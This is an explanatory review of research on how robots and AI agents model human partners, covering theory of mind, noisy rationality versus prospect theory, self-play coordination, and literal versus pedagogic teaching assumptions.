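The theory-of-mind robot started ahead of the black-box robot with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black-box robot caught up in most cases. That data again included drives planned with knowledge of the real driver. The black-box robot never overtook the theory-of-mind robot, which surprised the team because a flexible network should eventually predict an unusual driver better than a model with false assumptions.

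Some of the false assumptions were harmless. Drivers who panicked, had weaker controls or planned only one step ahead drove more slowly, which left more room to merge. The robot was wrong about why there would be a gap, but pulling into it was still the best plan.

Swamy and colleagues also took robots trained with the original driver and tested them with the altered ones, without further training. The theory-of-mind robot earned more reward than the black-box robot with the three slower drivers, the aggressive driver and the driver with an obstructed view. With the overcautious driver and the one who protected their blind spots, both robots did about as well as they had with the original driver. The black-box network's predictions got worse because the change in the driver's behaviour gave it unfamiliar inputs.

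### How a wrong prediction can lead to a better plan

The aggressive driver shows why better predictions did not give the black-box robot an advantage. The theory-of-mind robot overestimated how much this driver would slow down and merged in front of them. Merging still earned more reward over the whole drive than waiting would have.

The explanation is that the planner looked only a few steps ahead. Merging in front of an aggressive driver loses the robot points at first and gains them later, beyond the planner's horizon. The two errors can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose waiting earns 0 points. Merging in front would earn 2 points over the next few steps if the driver slowed down, but this driver won't, so it loses 1 point instead. Being in front then earns 4 points later in the drive.

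| Robot | What it expects from merging in front | What it does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct prediction, short horizon | −1 | waits | 0 |
| wrong prediction, short horizon | 2 | merges in front | 3 |
| correct prediction, long horizon | 3 | merges in front | 3 |

The wrong prediction helps only because it happens to push the robot toward getting in front, and the short horizon leaves out the later benefit of being there. If the robot had to leave the road soon, so that being in front was worth only 0.5 points later, the robot with the wrong prediction would end up with −0.5 and the accurate one with 0. Extending the horizon is a more dependable remedy. The result also depends on the team's reward function, and a designer who set a larger penalty for cutting in front of aggressive drivers could reach the opposite conclusion.

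A prediction affects what a robot does only if it changes which plan looks best. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver to make them leave its lane. Most wrong predictions also had the driver leaving the lane, so they led to the right plan, and random predictions were as useful as accurate ones. A designer who picks a human model by its accuracy alone may therefore pick the wrong one. The team designed the merge task so that predicting the robot's influence would matter.

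In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with models fitted to real people. In their version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a player build a house from a plan that only the player can see. The team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and trained neural networks to imitate them. They also built models that combined an imitating network with a planner that looks for moves towards the finished house.

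The best imitator predicted people's individual actions slightly better than the best combined model. But its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built 41% of the house, compared with 75% for the combined model and 80% for real people. The assistants trained with combined models were the most helpful overall. This comparison used simulated players, including some of the models the assistants had trained with, so it is weaker evidence about which assistant real people would find most useful.

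Swamy and colleagues do not conclude that theory of mind is always better. Their results come from one task, one kind of theory of mind and hypothetical human behaviour, and in another task a false assumption combined with a short horizon could hurt performance. They expect black-box methods to perform better on average, given enough data of the right kind. They suggest using a theory of mind to guide the robot while data is scarce, and a more flexible model once there is plenty.

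### Learning to drive without a model of people

Since 2019, faster simulators have greatly reduced the time and computing power needed for trial and error. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy with the same family of model-free methods that had failed at the merge. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy then achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, although it had not been trained on any human driving data. Its inputs include the positions and speeds of nearby cars, but not where their drivers want to go.

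This weakens the case against model-free learning, but the training still involved an assumption about other drivers. In **self-play**, every road user in the simulation runs a copy of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave the copies different driving styles, from cautious drivers to a few who would go against traffic, so that the policy would not depend on everyone behaving alike.

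The assumption is easier to see when the method works less well. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with a much smaller network, on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road, both driven by copies of the policy, would collide if neither slowed down. The car on the side road was supposed to give way. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome in only one case.

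The copies had learned to avoid each other in a manner that ignored the right of way, and a human driver on the main road would not know about it. The policy also got stuck when it tried to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked and neither moved again. Sisask and colleagues attribute their policy's poor results partly to its relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

A little human data can reduce this problem. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the imitator would do. Because every simulated car ran this second policy, the penalty also made the other simulated drivers more humanlike.

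In tests with recorded traffic, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for a system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving. However, adding the human data raised the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

None of these benchmarks settles the question from the merge task. The other cars in Cornelisse and colleagues' test replay their recorded paths whatever the policy does, so they cannot slow down to let its car in. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy largely among vehicles that follow simple programmed rules. Doing very well in such traffic doesn't show that a policy can predict how a person will react to it.

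### Comparisons with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building study comes closest to a direct comparison. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which blocks belong in the house and what the player will do next, and trains by planning with these predictions. They compared it with assistants trained by model-free learning, first with a simulated player on houses that none of the assistants had seen:

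| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best model-free version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

A model-free assistant has to learn both what the player wants and how to help from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. Predicting what the player wants separately from choosing actions avoids this. After training, AssistanceZero performed just as well with its planner switched off, so the planning was useful mainly for learning.

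Sixteen people then each built a house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the other excess blocks.

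This is good evidence for working out a person's goal, but weaker evidence for theory of mind as a whole. The player and the assistant can both see everything that has been built, so the assistant never has to notice a false belief. The imitator had also learned from only nine sessions with the expert, and no participants worked with the model-free assistant.

Other recent studies with people leave similar gaps. In *DPMT* (2025), an agent that reasons about its partner's intentions scored higher than the other agents tested in all three kitchens of a cooking game. But the human partners followed set strategies, which probably made them easier to model than people who change their minds. *Learning to Assist* (2026) tested a robot that turns camera images and language directly into movements. All 16 participants finished an assembly task with it, but the study compared versions of the same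 robot, none of which modelled the person's mind.

The pilot by Mangalindan and colleagues included all three kinds of partner. The policy trained by reinforcement learning did worst, but it was trained only with a software partner, and the part of the system that evaluated its moves during training had access to that partner's hidden picture. It may therefore have done worst more because it was poorly prepared for human partners than because it lacked a theory of mind.

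### Should robots model minds at all?

Jung has a more basic objection, which better data would not remove. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, he argues that the approach misdescribes how people understand each other, and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- **Inside-out:** meaning starts as a hidden state in someone's mind, which causes the behaviour that others see.
- **Mentalizing:** understanding someone means inferring that hidden state.
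- **Sufficiency:** the behaviour and its context already contain everything an observer needs to interpret it.

Suppose someone in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the theory-of-mind account, you infer that they intend to greet you, so you wave back. Jung, drawing on sociological studies of conversation, thinks the movement is only a potential greeting and becomes one through the way the two of you respond to each other. Similarly, he thinks we should understand saying "thank you" less as the result of gratitude than as a response that the situation calls for.

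For a robot, this means treating each action as a hypothesis about what is going on. The robot acts, watches how the person responds, and repairs the interaction if the response is unexpected. Jung wants roboticists to train policies for starting, sustaining and repairing interaction, and to put less effort into reconstructing hidden states. He credits theory of mind with major advances but predicts that the range of social situations it can handle will plateau. His paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

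The merge task provides the best reply. The black-box robot that learned from its own drives took part in the interaction and updated its model after each round, but it never tried the one move that would have shown that drivers make room. The theory-of-mind robot tried this move because it already predicted that people would avoid collisions. A robot that learns by probing needs some idea of which probes are worth making, and assumptions about what people want can provide one. A bad probe is also much more dangerous on a motorway than in a hallway.

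One of Jung's examples also lends some support to theory of mind. He cites a 2016 driving planner by Dorsa Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues as evidence that a robot can model social dynamics instead of internal states. But the planner predicts what the human driver will do by assuming the driver maximises a reward function, which amounts to attributing a goal to the driver. Jung could answer that the reward function is only a convenient description of how one car responds to another, and that the planner succeeds because it takes part in the interaction.

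He also cites language models, which can produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible next action. This works less well when the person is mistaken about something. In stories about such mistakes, like the one about the mouldy Pringles, a reminder of what the person knew improved models' predictions.

The two approaches may also be more alike than they appear in the debate, because a robot can form a model of its partner without anyone designing one. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained model-free agents with memory to play a cooking game with simulated partners. Some partners were faster at preparing ingredients and others at serving soup, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. It earned rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards making it,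 but none for modelling its partner.

The team then trained a simple program to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. The program's accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a game and rose as the agent gained experience with its partner. When the team swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

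Agents that could not influence their partner's choice of job stored much less about its abilities, even though they had trained with the same variety of partners. This fits Jung's view that taking part in an interaction matters more than watching it. But taking part gave agents a model of their partner, although it covered only the partner's speed at two jobs and not what the partner believed or wanted.

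## What does it cost to assume that people decide rationally?

The car that merged ahead of another driver assumed that the driver would choose the best plan available to them. Most robots that model people assume something similar, usually with an allowance for mistakes. The usual choice is the exponential rule from Ana's kitchen, and roboticists call a person who follows it **Boltzmann-rational** or noisily rational:

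P(*a*) = exp(β × *R*(*a*)) / sum of exp(β × *R*(*a′*)) over every option *a′*

Here *R*(*a*) is the person's reward from option *a*, averaged over everything that might happen. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best option. The rule is popular because it is simple and can be applied to any task that has a reward function.

The noisily rational model treats mistakes as random slips, so when there are two options, it always gives the better one at least half the probability. If most people choose the worse one, the model is misspecified, because no value of β can reproduce their choices. The closest it can get is to give both options equal probability.

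### A sure $100 or a likely $130

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 130 = $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. A Boltzmann model with β at 0.1 per dollar predicts that they will gamble 60% of the time. Increasing β to 1, which makes the modelled person more rational, raises the prediction to 98%.

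**Cumulative prospect theory**, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people perceive rewards and probabilities. They feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In symbols:

perceived value of a gain *G* = *G*^α

perceived value of a loss *L* = −λ × *L*^κ

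perceived weight of a probability *p* = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α and κ are below 1, an extra $10 feels smaller on top of $1,000 than on top of $10. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The exponent γ distorts the probabilities, and the full theory allows a different one for losses.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.9 and γ = 0.6. The sure $100 feels like 63.1 and the $130 like 79.9, while the 80% chance gets a weight of 60%. The gamble is therefore worth 0.6 × 79.9, or about 47.8, to this person, who would be just as happy with a certain $74. Kwon and colleagues put the perceived values into the same exponential rule, so the modelled person still makes random errors in addition to being biased.

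| Human model (β = 0.1) | Value of the sure $100 | Value of the gamble | Predicted chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 100 | 104 | 60% |
| Prospect theory | 63.1 | 47.8 | 18% |

Almost all of the difference comes from the distorted probability. If the person gave the 80% chance its proper weight, the gamble would feel worth 63.9, still slightly more than the alternative.

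### Yellow lights and unstable towers

Kwon and colleagues brought prospect theory into human–robot collaboration, starting with a survey about driving. An autonomous car needs to turn left across the path of an approaching driver whose light has just turned yellow, and it has to predict whether the driver will stop or accelerate. The team asked 30 people online to imagine being that driver, on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine.

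The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Some questions gave no odds, some stated them, and some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked. Most people chose to stop in all these conditions, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating was the better choice.

Prospect theory can explain this caution. With γ at 0.6, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13%. Suppose the fine for lateness is $40. Accelerating costs 0.05 × $500 = $25 on average, which is less than the fine, so a rational driver accelerates. A driver who gives the risk a weight of 13% feels it as a loss of about $67, and stops. Loss aversion does not affect this choice, because both options are losses and λ magnifies them equally.

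The two human models predicted people's answers about equally well when the light usually turned red. When it rarely did, the prospect-theory model was significantly more accurate. The team also simulated reckless drivers who accelerated towards a light that was very likely to turn red, and only the prospect-theory model could account for their behaviour.

Assuming that people decide rationally does little harm when one option is clearly better. In questions where the expected rewards were far apart, people chose the better option 93% of the time. The assumption fails when the options are close, which is also when the person loses least by choosing the worse one. Turning down the $130 gamble, for example, loses only $4 on average. The greater harm comes when the robot acts on its bad prediction, such as by turning left in front of a car that isn't going to stop.

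The second task measured the consequences of assuming rationality in a safer setting. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey preferred the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory and chose the stable design in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann model predicted the unstable one, so the robot using it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. With the prospect-theory model, teams finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with this robot. Their preference for it fell just short of significance, and their ratings of how well each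 robot understood them did not differ significantly.

The towers also show how much the theory's predictions depend on its adjustable numbers. With the values from the $130 example, a 20% chance gets a weight of 26%, and the unstable tower scores higher than the stable one (17.2 against 14.8), but most participants chose the stable tower. Lowering α to 0.7 reverses the prediction, to 6.8 against 8.1. A designer therefore has to fit the numbers to people's choices in a similar task rather than take them from a textbook. Kwon and colleagues warn that with too little data, the extra numbers could make the model fit chance patterns. In the online tower survey, they judged both models on the same choices used to fit them, which favours the more flexible model. The laboratory experiment is more convincing because it measured whether the robot got in the way.

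Their robot also has to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. The main studies covered single decisions, although the team found a similar advantage for sequences of decisions in a simple grid world.

A robot that can predict a person's bias can either adapt to it or counteract it. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) describes a robot that uses its knowledge of a person's risk aversion to counteract it and earn the team more reward. That is reasonable if the person wants as many points as possible. But someone who builds the stable tower may dislike watching towers fall. In that case, the reward function is wrong, and a robot that "corrects" the person overrules what they want.

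### Working out a partner's attitude to risk

People differ in how they feel about risk, and asking them is not a reliable way to find out. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* describes an online game in which people shopped for groceries during the pandemic. The game rewarded speed, but quicker routes to the milk passed more customers with COVID. Players took more risks in the game than they had said they would in a survey.

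A robot can learn more from what people choose. Suppose it thinks a partner is equally likely to fit either model in the table above. A rational partner takes the sure $100 40% of the time, and a risk-averse one takes it 82% of the time. After the partner takes it once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are risk-averse from 50% to 67%. After they take it three times in a row, the probability is about 90%.

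Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that adapts to a partner whose attitude to risk is unknown. This requires information about how partners with different attitudes would play. Smith and Zhang explain how they generate such partners in a workshop paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent values an action by averaging over the situations it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Smith and Zhang replace this average with the distorted one from prospect theory. Each setting of the theory's parameters produces a different way of playing, from very cautious to reckless. The method assumes that players reason only a limited number of levels deep about each other, and it needs no recordings of people.

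In simulations, the agent did significantly better than one that assumed a rational partner. Its teams performed better and coordinated more smoothly, and it was more predictable and kept closer to its partner's preferences about risk. The simulated partners had the kind of bias that the agent was designed to recognize, so the results show the value of adapting to such a bias if people have it, but not how well the agent would understand a real person.

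### When the robot gets the attitude wrong

In the workshop paper, Smith and Zhang tested what happens when a robot misjudges its partner. They trained one robot to work with cautious people and another to work with risk-takers, then paired each robot with both kinds of people. The analysis covered 38 participants, who each played seven games in which they and the robot chased a target together and decided which risks to take.

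Smith and Zhang tried to induce different attitudes to risk in their participants. They told some people that a large penalty was likely, to make them cautious, and others that a small penalty was unlikely, to make them bold. They excluded eight more people who did not respond as intended. The experiment therefore changed people's beliefs about the odds at least as much as their feelings about risk, and a robot with the wrong model was partly wrong about those beliefs.

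When the robot had the wrong model of the person, the team earned significantly less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with people. Games took longer, and the robot was worse at predicting what the person would do. The team also took more risks when the person was cautious and fewer when the person was bold. Participants rated the mismatched robot as less trustworthy and trusted it less as the games went on. The paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

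It is unclear whether a wrong guess about someone's attitude is worse than assuming they are rational. The workshop study had no robot that assumed rationality, and the simulations compared such a robot only with one that could adapt. An invented example suggests that the answer depends on how confident each model's predictions are. Suppose the partner is the earlier risk-averse person, who takes the gamble 18% of the time. The robot can prepare for the gamble or the safe choice, or it can wait. It earns 2 points for preparing correctly, loses 4 for preparing wrongly, and gets 0 for waiting.

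| What the robot assumes | Predicted chance of the gamble | What it does | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk-averse (correct) | 18% | prepares for the safe choice | 0.9 |
| rational, with many slips (β = 0.1) | 60% | waits | 0 |
| rational, with few slips (β = 1) | 98% | prepares for the gamble | −2.9 |
| risk-seeking | 90% | prepares for the gamble | −2.9 |

Assuming that a person is rational is the safer of the two mistakes only when the model's β is low enough to keep the robot uncertain. A model of a risk-seeking person would be just as safe if the robot gave it no more than 60% confidence. Smith and Zhang reach a similar conclusion and plan to make the robot account for its uncertainty about the person's attitude.

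### Partners who play like the robot

An agent trained through self-play can also come to expect a near-perfect partner, even if no one writes that assumption into a formula, because it learns to rely on whatever copies of itself do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly this can turn out in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup.

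Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argue that it works in those games because the players are opponents. In their example of a competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In their cooperative example, an agent that counts on its partner's help expects 8 points, but gets 1 if the partner blunders.

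The team recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained networks to imitate them. They used one set of imitators to train an agent and a separate set as stand-ins for people in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-ins, and struggled to match even a simple imitator. The agent trained with imitators did much better. It also scored higher than the self-play agents with real people in most kitchens, though the advantage was smaller and only sometimes significant.

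Human mistakes explain only part of the gap, since an agent trained with the stand-ins scored far higher with the same imperfect partners. The self-play agents had also learned habits that their partners didn't share. Two competent cooks can still block each other in a narrow corridor because only one of them expects to go round clockwise.

The study also comes closest to testing how a wrong model of a specific partner compares with an assumption of optimal play. One planner expected its partner to follow the best joint plan, and recalculated after every move. Another used an imitator as its model of the partner. In the two kitchens where the team could run both planners, the second did better only when its model was exact. With an inexact model it could do much worse, because the two cooks got stuck. Yet the agent trained by reinforcement learning benefited from a similarly inexact model.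 One likely reason is that the planner treated each prediction as certain, while the trained agent had practised what to do in a wide range of situations.

Later researchers gave agents more varied partners to practise with. In fictitious co-play, an agent practises with many separately trained self-play agents, including half-trained versions that still play badly. This prepares it for clumsy partners but may not prepare it for people's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the practice partners cook onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. The paper proposes assuming from the start that people have biases of their own.

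Another approach is to train partners that follow deliberately different habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in one kitchen, people scored higher with an agent trained this way than with an expert human partner. Ordinary self-play would have taught the best-matching habit in only about half of the situations where habits mattered. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that practice with a range of imperfect partners helped in games with 40 people, although agents still generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents.

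Most of this research tests agents in the same kitchens they trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on coordinating with new partners in Overcooked, nearly all of which vary only the partner (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*). They trained their own agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In games with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five earlier agents, even though four of those had trained in the test kitchens and it had not. The participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. When agents were paired with other AI agents in 100 newly generated kitchens, those that had trained in a single kitchen failed.

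Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like after each move, which depends partly on what the other cook does. Without this training, it coordinated less well with unfamiliar AI partners. The agent's internal state came to contain information about its partner's next move and skill level, much as Mon-Williams and colleagues found in their cooking game. The agent was therefore estimating how its actual partner would behave instead of expecting a perfect one. It did not have to estimate false beliefs or attitudes to risk, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen and a soup never fails by chance.

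Self-play may not always lead to private habits. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents wrote programs to play a newer version of Overcooked. The agents were told to maximize only the score a program earns when playing with a copy of itself, yet the programs could also coordinate with partners they had not met. Those partners were other programs, though, and coding agents that have learned from similar text may share habits that a human player would not.

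## Is it safer to assume that a person is teaching the robot or just doing the task?

A robot that learns what someone wants by watching them has to assume something about why they act as they do. They may just be doing the task, or they may know the robot is learning and be demonstrating the task to it. The same action can mean different things in the two cases.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person **literal** if they just do the task and **pedagogic** if they choose actions that teach the robot the goal. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic. Since a robot often can't tell which kind of person it is watching, Milli and Dragan asked which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

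### Why a person would teach

**Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task as efficiently as they can. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is. The game gives the person a reason to teach this way, because both receive more reward when the robot understands the goal.

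In one example, the person and the robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Only the person knows θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples earn 1.02 points and one of each earns 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would copy the preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person has given up 0.02 points, and the robot's work is worth 4.1 points more. Making one of each beats making two staples if

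1 + 50 > (2 + 90) × (1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446

and the same calculation for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92, or about 0.554. A person who ignored the robot would choose one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The robot can benefit from this lesson even if it assumes the person is just doing the task. When it sees one paperclip and one staple, it makes 50 of each under either assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed the demonstrator was just doing the task, learned significantly more from demonstrations designed to teach it than from expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited another good area.

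People teach like this too. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 60 people online move a marker across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points when stepped on, which gives eight possible reward functions. All the participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just played. The other half also learned that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

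People who were just playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching made detours across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The teachers revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. An off-the-shelf learning algorithm that assumed people were just doing the task inferred the reward function better from the teachers' routes than from the other group's.

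### A robot that expects to be taught

If people teach, a robot might learn faster by expecting them to. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) designed a robot that does this and called it pragmatic, after the way a listener works out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The person's behaviour and the robot's depend on each other, as with the Bayesian person in the plate example, so they solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

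In ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing they want salad. At one point the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

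With four possible recipes, the pairs succeeded this often:

| How rational the person is | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (makes many mistakes) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large, but the simulated people behaved exactly as each robot's model predicted. The comparison also changes the person and the robot at the same time, so it doesn't show what happens when a pragmatic robot works with someone who isn't teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster way to solve these games, which made larger problems solvable. In the computed solutions to those problems, the person again taught and the robot again interpreted their actions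 as teaching.

Even willing partners, like the two cooks in the narrow corridor, can misunderstand each other if they follow different conventions. In Fisac and colleagues' example, pressing a blue button to ask for a red object works only if both partners expect it.

### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan use a smaller example to show what can go wrong. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person walk to a destination that is equally easy to reach by pavement or grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

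Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass is allowed is now

literal robot: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

pedagogic robot: (0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0

Each robot draws the right conclusion when the person behaves as it expects. If a literal robot watches a pedagogic person, its conclusion is too weak, because it still gives a 1/3 chance to something the person has ruled out. If a pedagogic robot watches a literal person who just happened to prefer the pavement, it is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

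Extending the example beyond its single walk makes the difference clearer. Each further walk on the pavement brings the literal robot closer to the teacher's meaning, and the probability it assigns to the alternative falls to 1/5 and then 1/9. The pedagogic robot cannot recover from its mistake, because it has already ruled out the only possibility that would explain the literal person crossing the grass. If the person does so the next day, Bayes' rule gives no answer. A designer can avoid zero probabilities by allowing for human error, as most models do, but the robot may still need a lot of evidence to correct its mistake.

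The cost of each mistake depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it can take a shortcut across the grass, which earns it and the person 3 points if grass is allowed and loses them 1 point if it isn't. Keeping to the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is slightly more than 0. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing the person on the grass. These are their average scores when grass is allowed half the time:

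| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

### Why one mistake is never worse than the other

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order, apart from ties, in any common-payoff game, which is a game where the person and the robot receive the same reward. Write *H*₀ for the literal person, *H*₁ for the pedagogic person, *R*₀ for the literal robot, *R*₁ for the pedagogic robot, and *U* for the reward a pair earns. The proof has three steps:

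1. *U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀), because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it.
3. *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

Joining them gives

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)

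A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the second pair always does worse, but the proof allows a tie. If the robots in the grass example only had to guess whether grass was allowed, they would make the same guesses. Both would guess "forbidden" after seeing the person on the pavement, but with different confidence.

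The proof makes two assumptions about behaviour: the robot plays its best response to the kind of person it expects, and the person's teaching works at least as well with a literal robot as simply doing the task would. The person does not have to be rational in any other way. The proof is not specific to demonstrations, so it also covers a robot that learns from corrections or from evaluators' judgements.

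People can break the second assumption, for example by teaching in a way that confuses the robot because they misunderstand how it learns. The result also doesn't apply to the plate-carrying robot, whose reward differs from the person's.

Despite the theorem, a designer who is fairly sure that users will teach could still prefer the pedagogic robot to the literal one, provided that its model of teaching is accurate. The theorem compares two mistakes without accounting for how common each one is. In the shortcut example, if a share *q* of people teach, the pedagogic robot earns 0.75 + 0.75*q* points on average, which is more than the literal robot's 1 point when *q* is above 1/3.

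### What happened with real demonstrations

To find out how accurate such a model is, Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. Each robot first treated the eight reward functions as equally likely, updated its belief after every move, and finally named the most probable one.

The pedagogic robot used a model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The modelled teacher tries to earn points on the grid and gets a bonus for every increase in the probability that a literal observer assigns to the correct answer. Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's settings so that its paths looked like real people's.

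With simulated people who followed the models exactly, the pedagogic robot did best when it was being taught, as the theorem predicts. With recordings of real people, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate when people were just playing than the literal robot was when people were teaching, which also fits the theorem.

Surprisingly, the literal robot did no worse than the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, which is the situation the pedagogic robot was designed for. The literal robot was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant.

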